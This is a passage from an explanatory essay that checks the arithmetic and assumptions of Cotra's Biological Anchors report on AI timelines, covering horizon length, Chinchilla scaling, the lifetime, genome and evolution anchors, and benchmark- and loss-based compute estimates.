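| Median in Epoch AI's summary, FLOP | 1e32 | 3e34 | 1e37 |
| Product of Cotra's central values, FLOP | 2e32 | 2e35 | 2e38 |

The draft says the long range starts at 8.8 hours, but a range that spans 3 orders of magnitude with a median of one year would have to start at 1e6 seconds (about a week and a half).

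The bottom row multiplies F = 1e16 by 6.5e14 signals and by the median horizon. The results are about 20, 7 and 2 times her stated medians. Epoch AI's medians also differ from hers by a factor of ten in the short and long cases. Any of these figures could therefore be off by about an order of magnitude, even if the assumptions are right.

The choice of range matters much more than these discrepancies, because her short and long medians are 7 OOMs apart, while Carlsmith's whole range for the brain's computation spans 4.

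### Experiments on horizon length

The formula assumes that doubling the horizon doubles the training compute. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested this assumption. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The researchers trained a small network to name handwritten digits and rewarded each correct answer immediately. They then made the problem artificially harder by crediting each reward to roughly the last h answers, where h is the horizon, instead of only the answer that earned it.

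Their theory predicted that the noise in each adjustment would have one part that belongs to the task and another that grows with h. Noisier adjustments need proportionally more examples to average out, so the amount of data should follow a straight line that doesn't start at zero:

data needed = a + b × h.

They tried horizons from 1 to 256 and counted the attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed such a line closely, though less closely for short horizons and larger models.

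The constant a can make a large difference. Suppose a task takes 1,000,000 + 10,000 × h examples. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 10 increases the data requirement by only 9%. At very long horizons, the requirement does grow in proportion to h, as Cotra assumes. But a forecaster who measured it at h = 1 and multiplied by a million to estimate it at h = 1,000,000 would predict about 1e12 examples, a hundred times the 1e10 the task would actually take. Hilton and colleagues didn't know whether realistic tasks have a constant small enough to ignore.

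Each digit in their test was also independent of the last, so the network never had to explore or find a long sequence of actions that leads to a reward. This is one of the hardest parts of long tasks, and a task that requires it could need more data than the line suggests.

Their comparison of games gives some support to a large horizon term. To use compute most efficiently, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on a one-against-one version of *Dota 2* than on digits with h = 1. The researchers suggest that *Dota 2* has a longer horizon in some broader sense, though they had no independent measure of it. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post about the paper, concludes that the results might justify more confidence in Cotra's neural network estimates, which could move a forecast in either direction.

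*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* is more sceptical about using the formula in practice. Developers can do most of the training on short problems and only a little on long ones, so multiplying all the data by the horizon of the final task gives too high a figure. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback within hours or days, but nobody knows how to break the job into parts and weigh them. The review tentatively concludes that refining the estimate of H isn't worth the effort. In a reply to a reader, its author recommends keeping Cotra's broad distribution and perhaps leaning towards shorter horizons. That seems reasonable, since most of the known errors make the formula's answer too high, with the missing exploration as the main exception.

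### Chinchilla and the data term

Researchers know more about how many signals a model of a given size needs, which is the other half of the data question. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law for language models, which implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years, developers trained most large language models, including GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters), on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

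In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Models did badly if they were too small for the budget, or so large that they saw too little text, so the best size was in between. Both the best size and the best number of tokens grew roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

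They then tested the prediction at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0% correctly.

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter follows from the shape of the fitted law. Write D for the number of tokens and L for the model's prediction error:

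L = E + A/P^u + B/D^v.

E is the error that no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Compute is proportional to P × D. Minimising L for a fixed amount of compute gives

u × A/P^u = v × B/D^v,

so D grows as P^(u/v), and u/v plays the part of Cotra's α. Experiments find u and v almost equal, which makes α about 1 and the ratio D/P almost constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives rough values of u = v = 0.35 and B = 2.85A. The best ratio is then 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20.

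The laws give very different amounts of data for a model with 3e14 parameters.

| Scaling law | Data grows as | Data for 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, extended from GPT-3 | P^0.37 | 5e12 |
| Cotra | P^0.8 | 6.5e14 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | P^1.0 | 6e15 |

The table treats one token as one useful signal. Cotra's figure is much closer to Chinchilla's than to the one from Kaplan's law. For a model of GPT-3's size, her formula gives 1.7 trillion tokens, more than five times what GPT-3 was trained on and about half of what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Her formula and Chinchilla's agree at about 4 billion parameters, so the video-game example hardly changes. A model with 3e14 parameters is almost 5 OOMs larger, and the exponents differ by 0.2, so at that size Chinchilla's law gives about 1 OOM more tokens than hers.

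If the model's size stays the same, Chinchilla therefore raises all three of Cotra's medians about ninefold, to roughly 1e32, 3e35 and 1e39 FLOP.

This is still a long extrapolation. The largest model in the fitted experiments had 16 billion parameters, nearly 20,000 times fewer than 3e14. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at large budgets, which would mean more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their results, cites later work in which better data lowers the ratio. The exponent α is less certain outside language. The games and digit tasks that Hilton and colleagues studied correspond to an α between about 0.25 and 1.5, though Hilton and colleagues suspect that careful measurements might give about 1 everywhere.

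A reader of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* calculated that varying the exponent from 0.3 to 1.6 would change the requirement by something like 15 OOMs. This overstates the difference, because any scaling law also has to fit existing models. Over the 5 OOMs beyond those models, the requirements for the two exponents differ by about 6.5 OOMs, still nearly as much as the gap between Cotra's short and long horizons. The review itself gives more than even odds that the exponent is 1.

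### Could experts in 2020 have found this?

Hoffmann and colleagues published in March 2022, about two years after Kaplan and colleagues. Cotra and Davidson both allow about 2 to 5 years of trying, so the result arrived near the early end of that range.

Hoffmann and colleagues got this result with ordinary transformers, mainly by changing how they ran the experiments. One change was to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually and finish training when it is low. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took readings partway through, while the rate was still high, so short training runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the preference for large models with little data to readings from early in training. Many of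 Kaplan's models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

The experts in the hypothetical would very probably have found the better ratio, even though the mistake lasted for two years at several leading laboratories. A laboratory could usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it had little chance to discover that another size would have been better. The experts don't have this limit and could have repeated the comparison at every scale up to the final one. The largest of the nine budgets was only 3e21 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2020.

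Missing it would not have cost them much either. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a report on a family of language models, fits a curve to Chinchilla's results that shows how much worse the error becomes at other ratios for the same compute. With τ tokens per parameter, the proportional increase is

0.023 × [ln √(20/τ)]².

At Cotra's ratio of about two, the error is 3% higher than the lowest achievable with the same compute, and at Gopher's ratio of about one it is 5% higher. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on MMLU shows that a few per cent can matter, but a model trained at Cotra's ratio would still have been fairly close to the best one for its compute.

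This also complicates the ninefold increase. Twenty tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute, but a model can reach the same ability at other ratios. Meta, for example, trained LLaMA-3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes little compute to run. Cotra takes the model's size from the brain and then asks how much data a model of that size needs, which Chinchilla doesn't directly answer. If 6.5e14 signals would have been enough for a model with 3e14 parameters, they would still have been enough after someone discovered a better ratio. The experts could then have used the same compute to train a model a third of the size on three times the data, and probably done slightly better.

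## Three shortcuts from biology: a lifetime, the genome and evolution

The estimates from model size span a wide range, from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, mostly because nobody knows the effective horizon length. Cotra also made three estimates that rely more heavily on biology. Her lifetime and evolution estimates start from the computation that went into producing a capable human brain, and don't use model size or horizon length. Her genome estimate uses the same formula as the model-size estimates but takes the number of parameters from human DNA.

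| Anchor | Biological quantity | Cotra's median, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e24 FLOP, done by one brain in 32 years | 1e27 |
| Genome | 7.5e8 bytes of DNA | 3e33 |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP, done by all nervous systems so far | 1e41 |

The wiki page *Bio Anchors* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who rejects Cotra's method, has suggested that the right comparison for training lies between evolution and a human childhood. The two are 17 orders of magnitude apart in compute, a range so wide that the claim is likely to be true.

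### One human lifetime

Cotra supposes that a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, the computation done in that time is

1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP,

only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. A growing child is a working example of a system that learns to do human jobs, so the anchor assumes that the learning methods of 2020 were about as efficient as a child, after a correction for their shortcomings.

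She sets the correction at 3 OOMs, which she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason it is so large is that existing models needed many human lifetimes of experience, about 100 for GPT-3, 200 for OpenAI's *Dota 2* program and 10,000 for AlphaStar. Another is that her 1 OOM allowance for running a model counts about twice in training, because it also raises the data requirement.

She also thinks that training resembles manufacturing more than everyday operation. In the comparisons, machines tend to be 3 to 5 OOMs worse than living things in what it takes to make them, a larger gap than in the energy they use. Finally, babies may start with some knowledge that evolution gave them, such as what faces look like or how objects move. Researchers would have to build this knowledge in by trial and error, or let the model learn it.

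The correction brings the median to 1e27, with a long tail of higher values. (Cotra later rules out some of the lowest values, which moves the median to about 1e28.)

The best case for the lifetime anchor is that a transformative model might be much smaller than a brain. Suppose it ran on 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, had about the same number of parameters, and got a useful signal every 1 to 10 seconds. The formula for training compute then gives between 1e23 and 7e25 FLOP, which is close to the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. Cotra thought this unlikely, since such a model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than the brain to do similar work. The lifetime anchor could also hold if a brain-sized model learned as efficiently as a child, but she knew of no plausible way to achieve that within 2 to 5 years.

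The scaling laws make the second possibility look unlikely. A model with 1e15 parameters needs about 1.7e15 signals by Cotra's formula. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and one subjective second per signal, training takes 1.7e31 FLOP. Training would take only 1e27 FLOP if each signal took less than a ten-thousandth of a subjective second.

Cotra's other objection is economic. If roughly 1e24 FLOP were enough, a company could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for $30 million to $1 billion. Many companies could have afforded that, and the return would have been hundreds of trillions of dollars a year. Economic growth would also have jumped directly from 3% a year to 30%, and technologies seldom improve so abruptly.

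This argument is good evidence against 1e24 FLOP but much weaker evidence against 1e27. Companies had not tried anything near 1e27, and Cotra herself treats their inaction as uninformative above that level. Models needed thousands of lifetimes to learn a single game, which is a better reason for doubt.

### The information in the genome

Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which is 2 bits of information, so the genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes, or 750 megabytes. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than directly among all possible arrangements of a brain's 1e14 or more synapses. The anchor is based on the assumption that human designers could get a similar advantage.

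Cotra therefore sets P, the number of parameters, to 7.5e8, and leaves the running cost at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Because the model has to acquire abilities that evolution selected for over whole generations, she takes a horizon between 1 and 32 subjective years, with a middle value of about 1.7e8 seconds (5 years). With the same scaling law as before, the steps are:

1. 1,700 × (7.5e8)^0.8 ≈ 2.1e10 signals.
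2. 2.1e10 × 1.7e8 ≈ 3.6e18 subjective seconds.
3. 3.6e18 × 1e16 ≈ 4e34 FLOP.

Her stated median is 3e33, about ten times lower, a discrepancy like the one in her short-horizon estimate. The horizon is still a guess, but this anchor has an advantage: its data requirement doesn't depend on extending a scaling law across five orders of magnitude, because researchers had already trained many models with around a billion parameters.

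Cotra offers two readings. The literal one is that researchers in 2020 could have designed a transformative model with only 7.5e8 parameters within a few years. She is quite sceptical of this. Such a model would perform over 10 million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, compared with about 30 for her ordinary network. An ordinary network is easy to design because it requires very little knowledge of how the brain works. Cutting its parameters by a factor of 400,000 would mean replacing most of what it learns with structure that someone has to invent, perhaps by finding out how genes direct the growth of the brain.

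She argues that if that were easy, researchers would already have done it to save money on language or image models. Even with the right design, stochastic gradient descent might search it badly. Changing one parameter would affect millions of operations at once, so the data needed could grow faster than it does for ordinary networks.

On the other reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the size of the genome only indicates how many of its training signals have to be long. Everything that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes fits into 750 megabytes, so there may not be much to learn at that timescale. A network with 3e14 parameters would still need about 6.5e14 signals, but only 2.1e10 of them, or about 1 in 30,000, would take years. If the rest took 32 seconds each, they would add only 2e32 FLOP to the 4e34 for the long ones. The total is almost the same on either reading,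 but researchers would have much less to do on this one.

Cotra finds it more plausible but still doubts it, because of the poor results of meta-learning up to 2020. Her test is the video-game learner that she had used to illustrate the training formula. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if the genome sets the data requirement, a mouse-like learner should need about 7.5e8 lessons of an hour each:

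1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 ≈ 2.7e23 FLOP,

or about $2.7 million (she prints $2.25 million). Researchers could afford that, unlike the $200 million for an ordinary network, and had tried various approaches, yet no such model existed.

However, the comparison is uneven because the $200 million comes from her scaling law, which requires about 20 signals per parameter for a model of that size, while the $2.7 million is based on only one. Under the same law, the genome version would cost about $77 million. Probably nobody in 2020 would have spent that on a model that learns video games, so the absence of such a model is weak evidence about the genome anchor. Her doubts about the literal reading don't depend on this test.

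### All of evolution

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. That period is roughly 2e16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 1e16.

To estimate the computation at a given moment, she looks at nematodes, the tiny worms that include *C. elegans*. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive today. Since *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, she credits each worm with 1e4 FLOP/s. Taking 1e21 worms as typical of the whole period gives

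1e16 seconds × 1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP.

Nematodes account for most of the sum because there are so many of them. A human brain does as much computation as 1e11 nematodes, but before agriculture there were fewer than 1e7 people, and so at least 1e14 nematodes per person. Nematodes therefore did about 1,000 times as much computation as all human brains together. Today's 7 billion people do about 7e24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematodes' 1e25, but the population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

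Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made a similar calculation from insects in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They assumed that each of the 1e19 living insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly (1e5), a deliberately high figure, and multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model, about 1.2 million with a realistic electrical model, and 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that with a detailed model. They estimated that a computer would need between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to rerun a billion years of this neural activity in one year.

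Over the year, the total is between 3e38 and 3e51 FLOP, although the low end would be nearer 3e41 based on the neuron models they list. Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of this range because she counts about one operation per synapse per second. Most of the 13 orders of magnitude come from the choice of how much detail to simulate inside a neuron.

### Why forecasters treat it as a rough upper bound

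Evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers who aimed at it with as much computation should have a good chance of success. Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that this much compute or less would have been enough in 2020. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky treats bounding timelines as the purpose of the whole method, which he finds useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

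Her main evidence is how little compute machine learning had needed for abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. The whole AlphaStar training run used 1e23 FLOP, which is less compute than a second of evolution. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

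Natural selection is also an inefficient way to produce intelligence. The size of a population depends on how much food there is, so it is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival depends partly on luck, which makes it a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, and that harmful mutations keep recurring no matter how often they have killed their carriers. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding these inefficiencies might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 OOMs, and they know of no good way to tell which.

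Cotra nevertheless left the median at 1e41. She describes this as an easy fudge to make up for omissions such as the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. She also noted that lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would put it below her estimate for networks with long horizons, though the evolution anchor is supposed to represent a less efficient way of training.

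An amount of compute is an upper bound only if someone knows what to run on it. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt report Jennifer Lin's objection that rerunning evolution would also require a space of possible brain designs to search, comparable to the one that genes provide, and simulated bodies to connect the designs to their surroundings. Nobody knows how to specify a space that contains human-level designs and is practical to search, and the experts in the hypothetical have only a few years to find one. This may be a better reason to doubt the 90% figure than any error in counting worms, because more compute would not solve the problem.

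### The dispute over the worms

In his 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argued that including the nematodes does not make the overall forecast less trustworthy, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He wrote that a forecaster who kept only the medium-horizon network estimate would get almost the same result.

A critic replied that the computation inside a worm obviously has no bearing on how humans evolved, so the total is meaningless. Keeping it in the forecast suggested to the critic that Cotra's way of generating estimates was detached from reality, which is a reason to distrust her other estimates too. Similarly, if an economist's growth forecast gave weight to one absurd catastrophe and one absurd boom, the two might leave the average unchanged, but a minister who noticed them would question the rest.

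Alexander's arithmetic is right. The midpoint between 1e27 and 1e41, in powers of ten, is 1e34, close to the medium-horizon median of 3e34. The two anchors therefore leave the middle of the forecast roughly where it was, but they still widen it in both directions.

The critic has a point about biology. The last common ancestor of humans and nematodes lived at least 560 million years ago, by the dates Shulman and Bostrom cite. Since then, for more than nine-tenths of the period Cotra counts, natural selection among nematodes could change our ancestors' genes only indirectly, for instance through parasites. If the animals on our line had together done 1e22 FLOP/s throughout Cotra's period, as people did before agriculture, the total would be 1e38 FLOP.

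One reason to count the other branches, though, is that someone who reran evolution from the first neurons wouldn't know in advance which branch would produce intelligence, and would have to simulate many that didn't. Dropping only the nematodes wouldn't change the estimate much. A nematode with about 300 neurons and 1e4 FLOP/s uses about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 1e24 insect neurons would use 3e25 FLOP/s, more than all the nematodes.

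A designer could presumably abandon a branch of worms that had stopped getting smarter, so the full count is probably too high. Cotra uses 1e41 as both an upper bound and a central estimate, and an overcount is a problem only for the central estimate. The critic's wider conclusion doesn't follow, because the only inputs the network estimates share with this one are the general adjustment for 2020 architectures and the rough figure for computation per synapse.

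### Simulating the world as well as the brains

The evolution anchor includes no computation for the environment in which animals learn and survive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which needs a simulated board as well as a network to choose moves. He cares about the omission because he finds the anchor persuasive. He would expect a good chance of human-level intelligence if someone really did as much computation as evolution.

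Sempere found it hard to say how detailed the environment would have to be. His low-end example is the video game *Minecraft*, which runs on about 5e11 FLOP/s. For something closer to the real Earth, he points to a £1.2 billion weather and climate supercomputer that performs 6e16 FLOP/s. Running it for 1e16 seconds would add 6e32 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41. But it simulates only the atmosphere, and not, for example, the soil around a worm. At the high end, Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate of 1e60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

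To test the objection, suppose the environment may use 4e24 FLOP/s, less than half of what the brains use. The Earth's surface is about 5e14 square metres, so every 10-metre square gets almost 1e12 FLOP/s, roughly the power of a good graphics card. That would be enough for detailed video-game physics, although objects and animals would also have to move between neighbouring squares.

But the same budget divided among 1e21 worms is only 4,000 FLOP/s each, less than a worm's nervous system uses. Simulating a separate environment for each worm at 1e11 FLOP/s, less than *Minecraft* takes, would raise the total to 1e48 FLOP. The environment therefore adds either very little or about 7 OOMs, depending on whether each worm needs its own.

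Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this problem and thought an environment that took little compute to simulate would probably be enough. AI programs often learn in abstract settings such as simple games or symbolic mathematics. On their view, the best environment for evolving intelligence probably wouldn't look much like nature, because designers could make it reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Designers might also be able to test a simulated creature's abilities with far less computation than its brain would use in a lifetime.

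That reply is reasonable, but it changes what the anchor measures. Ahuja and Schmidt, who worked on the question in a mentorship programme in 2023, spent about 15 hours trying to identify the simplest world that could produce intelligence and made little progress. They observed that any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have taken rather than on what it took. The anchor was attractive because it needed no such speculation.

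Sempere suggests a change of about 0.1% for people who give the anchor little weight in their forecasts, and about 10% or more for those who rely on it.

### An estimate from energy

Another way to check 1e41 is to estimate how much computation the available energy could have powered. Ahuja and Schmidt started from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into FLOP. Ege Erdil had done this with the Landauer limit on erasing information, and got 1e45. No animal comes near that efficiency, so Ahuja and Schmidt used two rates from human biology instead. They got 6e40 FLOP from the brain's energy use and 2e40 from the whole body's. They recommend 2e40 as the upper bound, and think it is still conservative because most living things process information less efficiently than people do.

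Both figures are within a factor of five of Cotra's, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The Earth intercepts about 1.7e17 watts of sunlight, or 1.7e33 joules in 1e16 seconds. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule, so at that efficiency all the sunlight could power nearly 1e47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's 6e40 FLOP corresponds to about a millionth of that energy. The result therefore depends mostly on how much of the sunlight is counted, which is as hard to settle as the number of worms.

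Like Cotra's method, this one also depends on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which it uses for the conversion rate. Sempere's objection still applies, because the conversion rate is taken from brains and doesn't describe processes in the environment, even though Landauer's limit applies to any physical process that erases information.

### Planets where evolution failed

Intelligent life may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Suppose it evolves on only one in a million planets like Earth. Rerunning evolution until it succeeded would then take a million attempts on average, or 1e47 FLOP. But anyone who asks about the odds lives on a planet where intelligent life did evolve, so our existence may be weak evidence of how likely that was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to Erdil an estimate that this effect could add up to 6 orders of magnitude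 to the anchor.

What our existence implies about how common intelligence is depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so the fact that humans evolved favours neither possibility. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who began with even odds between intelligence evolving on every suitable planet and on one in a million would then favour the first by a million to one.

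The Self-Indication Assumption would almost eliminate the objection, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will dislike drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom therefore examine what the record of evolution shows without the assumption.

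Some of the best evidence on how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was, but they needn't find it in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also evolved these abilities separately, from more recent common ancestors. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't be extraordinarily hard on Earth, unless the wormlike ancestor already had some rare feature, acquired by luck, that all its descendants share. Octopus intelligence may also be a kind that could never develop into human intelligence.

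Timing gives some further evidence. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than the whole period T in which a planet can support life. On the rare planets where all of them succeed, the chance that the last one is finished by time t is

(t / T)^n.

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet might have stayed habitable for about 1.1 billion more. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing all of them this early is (4.5 / 5.6)^7, or roughly one in five. With a hundred steps it would be less than one in a billion, so there were probably only a few. By the same reasoning, at most one probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

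Luck in the origin of life or of complex cells doesn't affect Cotra's anchor, which starts with neurons that a programmer can write by hand. The octopus evidence makes it less likely that much of later evolution took extraordinary luck. But such luck could still have been needed for the first nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, or for the step from clever animals to people. The timing argument limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was, and a single step with odds of one in a million would add all 6 OOMs.

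## Estimating from trained models and imagined projects instead of brains

Forecasters can also estimate training compute without estimating the brain's FLOP/s. They can extrapolate the measured performance of trained models until it looks human, or they can assume an enormous amount of compute and ask what researchers would build with it. With either approach, they need some other way to tell when a model is good enough.

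### Extrapolating benchmark scores

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, along with results for seven smaller models of the same kind. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used all eight to project how well larger models would do. The benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) fell into 11 categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. The models saw at most 100 examples of each task and had no further training. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0% and the best achievable score as 100%.

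He plotted the scores against the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, rather than against model size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which was inefficiently many for the small ones and made them look too good for their size. He then used a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much compute it would take to reach each level of loss.

Most categories had improved at a similar, fairly steady rate, so a straight line fitted them well. But he suspected that progress would start to slow before scores reached 90%, and thought an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top was a more sensible median guess. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least 3 OOMs more compute than GPT-3, and he thought 5 to 6 OOMs would more likely than not be enough. Since GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, that means at least 3e26 FLOP and more probably 3e28 to 3e29. At 2020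 prices, the larger amounts would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Even for a single benchmark, the estimate depends on which curve is extrapolated. On LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, Finnveden estimated that matching people would take about 1e27 FLOP if scores kept improving as fast as they had been, or about 1e30 if they slowed to the rate of general word prediction.

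Some tasks clearly didn't follow a straight line. Scores in arithmetic and unscrambling stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose steeply. GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models. Finnveden didn't project a separate curve for ANLI, but he kept its scores in the average across categories.

Finnveden did not think near-perfect scores would amount to AGI. None of the benchmarks goes beyond what people can do, and high scores are little direct evidence that a model can make long-term plans or have new scientific ideas. He expected such a model to handle customer service, much of a personal assistant's work and routine research help, but probably not most of the economy's work. Matching the human score can also be easier than matching human judgment. If careful people disagree about a tenth of the questions, a model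 can get the same score as a person while handling those questions quite differently.

The results are more useful as a check on Cotra's parameter count. Her formula assumes that a model needs about as many parameters for short tasks as for long ones, so the size at which language models master short tasks estimates P. Training compute grows as the 1.74th power of model size under Finnveden's scaling law, so another 5.5 OOMs of compute correspond to a model about 1,450 times as large as GPT-3. That model would have 2.5e14 parameters, close to Cotra's 3e14. Finnveden counted this as some evidence that her median was roughly right.

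But her formula still depends on the effective horizon length. GPT-3's is one token, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to read. If AGI needed a horizon 100,000 times longer, or about seven hours, the 3e28 to 3e29 FLOP would become 3e33 to 3e34. Using the lower range as an estimate for AGI assumes that skill at short language tasks carries over almost completely to long ones.

### Bounding the requirement from the loss

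Matthew Barnett proposed a method that doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks. His post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) explains the idea, and *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the mathematics. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls the method the direct approach.

The method assumes that a model is competent if nobody can tell its work from an expert's, because any defect would make the two distinguishable. Suppose a chess grandmaster has to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a model's play from that of another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. A model can also be competent without imitating people, since a program can play Go superbly in a way that no person would. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed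 to match their performance.

Barnett and Besiroglu apply this to text using the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They treat its irreducible error, E, as the unpredictability of human writing itself. For a model with loss L, the gap L − E measures how far its predictions are from a perfect imitator's.

The gap also determines how quickly a judge can identify the model. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model are to write each next word. The judge reads a text and starts with even odds on who wrote it. A word that the model is twice as likely to use doubles the odds on the model. Three words that favour the model by factors of 2, 3 and 2 bring the odds to 12 to 1. In logarithms, each word adds to a running total, and L − E is the average amount that a token adds. A judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1, or about 90% confidence, needs roughly

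ln 10 / (L − E)

tokens. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives this simplified formula. Barnett and Besiroglu's own version also allows for the chance that the judge stops at the wrong answer.

Human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person updates s times more slowly than the ideal judge and call s the slowdown factor. The length of text that a human judge needs is then

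k = s × ln 10 / (L − E).

Liu also works out how the gap shrinks with training compute C, for models with the best balance of size and data:

L − E = 1070 / C^0.154.

Combining the two formulas gives the compute for any chosen length of text:

C = [1070 × k / (s × ln 10)]^6.5.

Epoch AI considers scientific research a strong candidate for a task that would transform the economy if AI could do it, so its example is a model that writes scientific papers that look as if humans wrote them. The calculation for a single paper is as follows.

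1. The average paper is 8.4 pages long. At 500 words a page and three-quarters of a word per token, that is k = 5,600 tokens.
2. Staff at Epoch AI guessed the slowdown factor in an internal poll, with a median of about 53.
3. The gap has to fall to 53 × 2.303 / 5,600 ≈ 0.022.
4. C^0.154 is therefore 1070 / 0.022, or about 49,000.
5. Raising this to the power 6.5 gives C ≈ 3e30 FLOP.

By the same formulas, Chinchilla has a gap of about 0.23. The ideal judge would recognise its writing after 10 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 520.

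Because of the power of 6.5, the result is extremely sensitive to the length of the text and the skill of the judge. A tenfold increase in either raises the compute needed by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The table applies the formula to the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the slowdown factors in Epoch AI's poll. For text length, it uses the length of one paper and the median and 85th percentile of Barnett and Besiroglu's estimates.

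| Length of text | Slowdown 290 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 5e25 FLOP | 3e30 FLOP | 1.5e35 FLOP |
| 21,000 tokens | 2.5e29 FLOP | 1.5e34 FLOP | 8e38 FLOP |
| 142,000 tokens | 6e34 FLOP | 4e39 FLOP | 2e44 FLOP |

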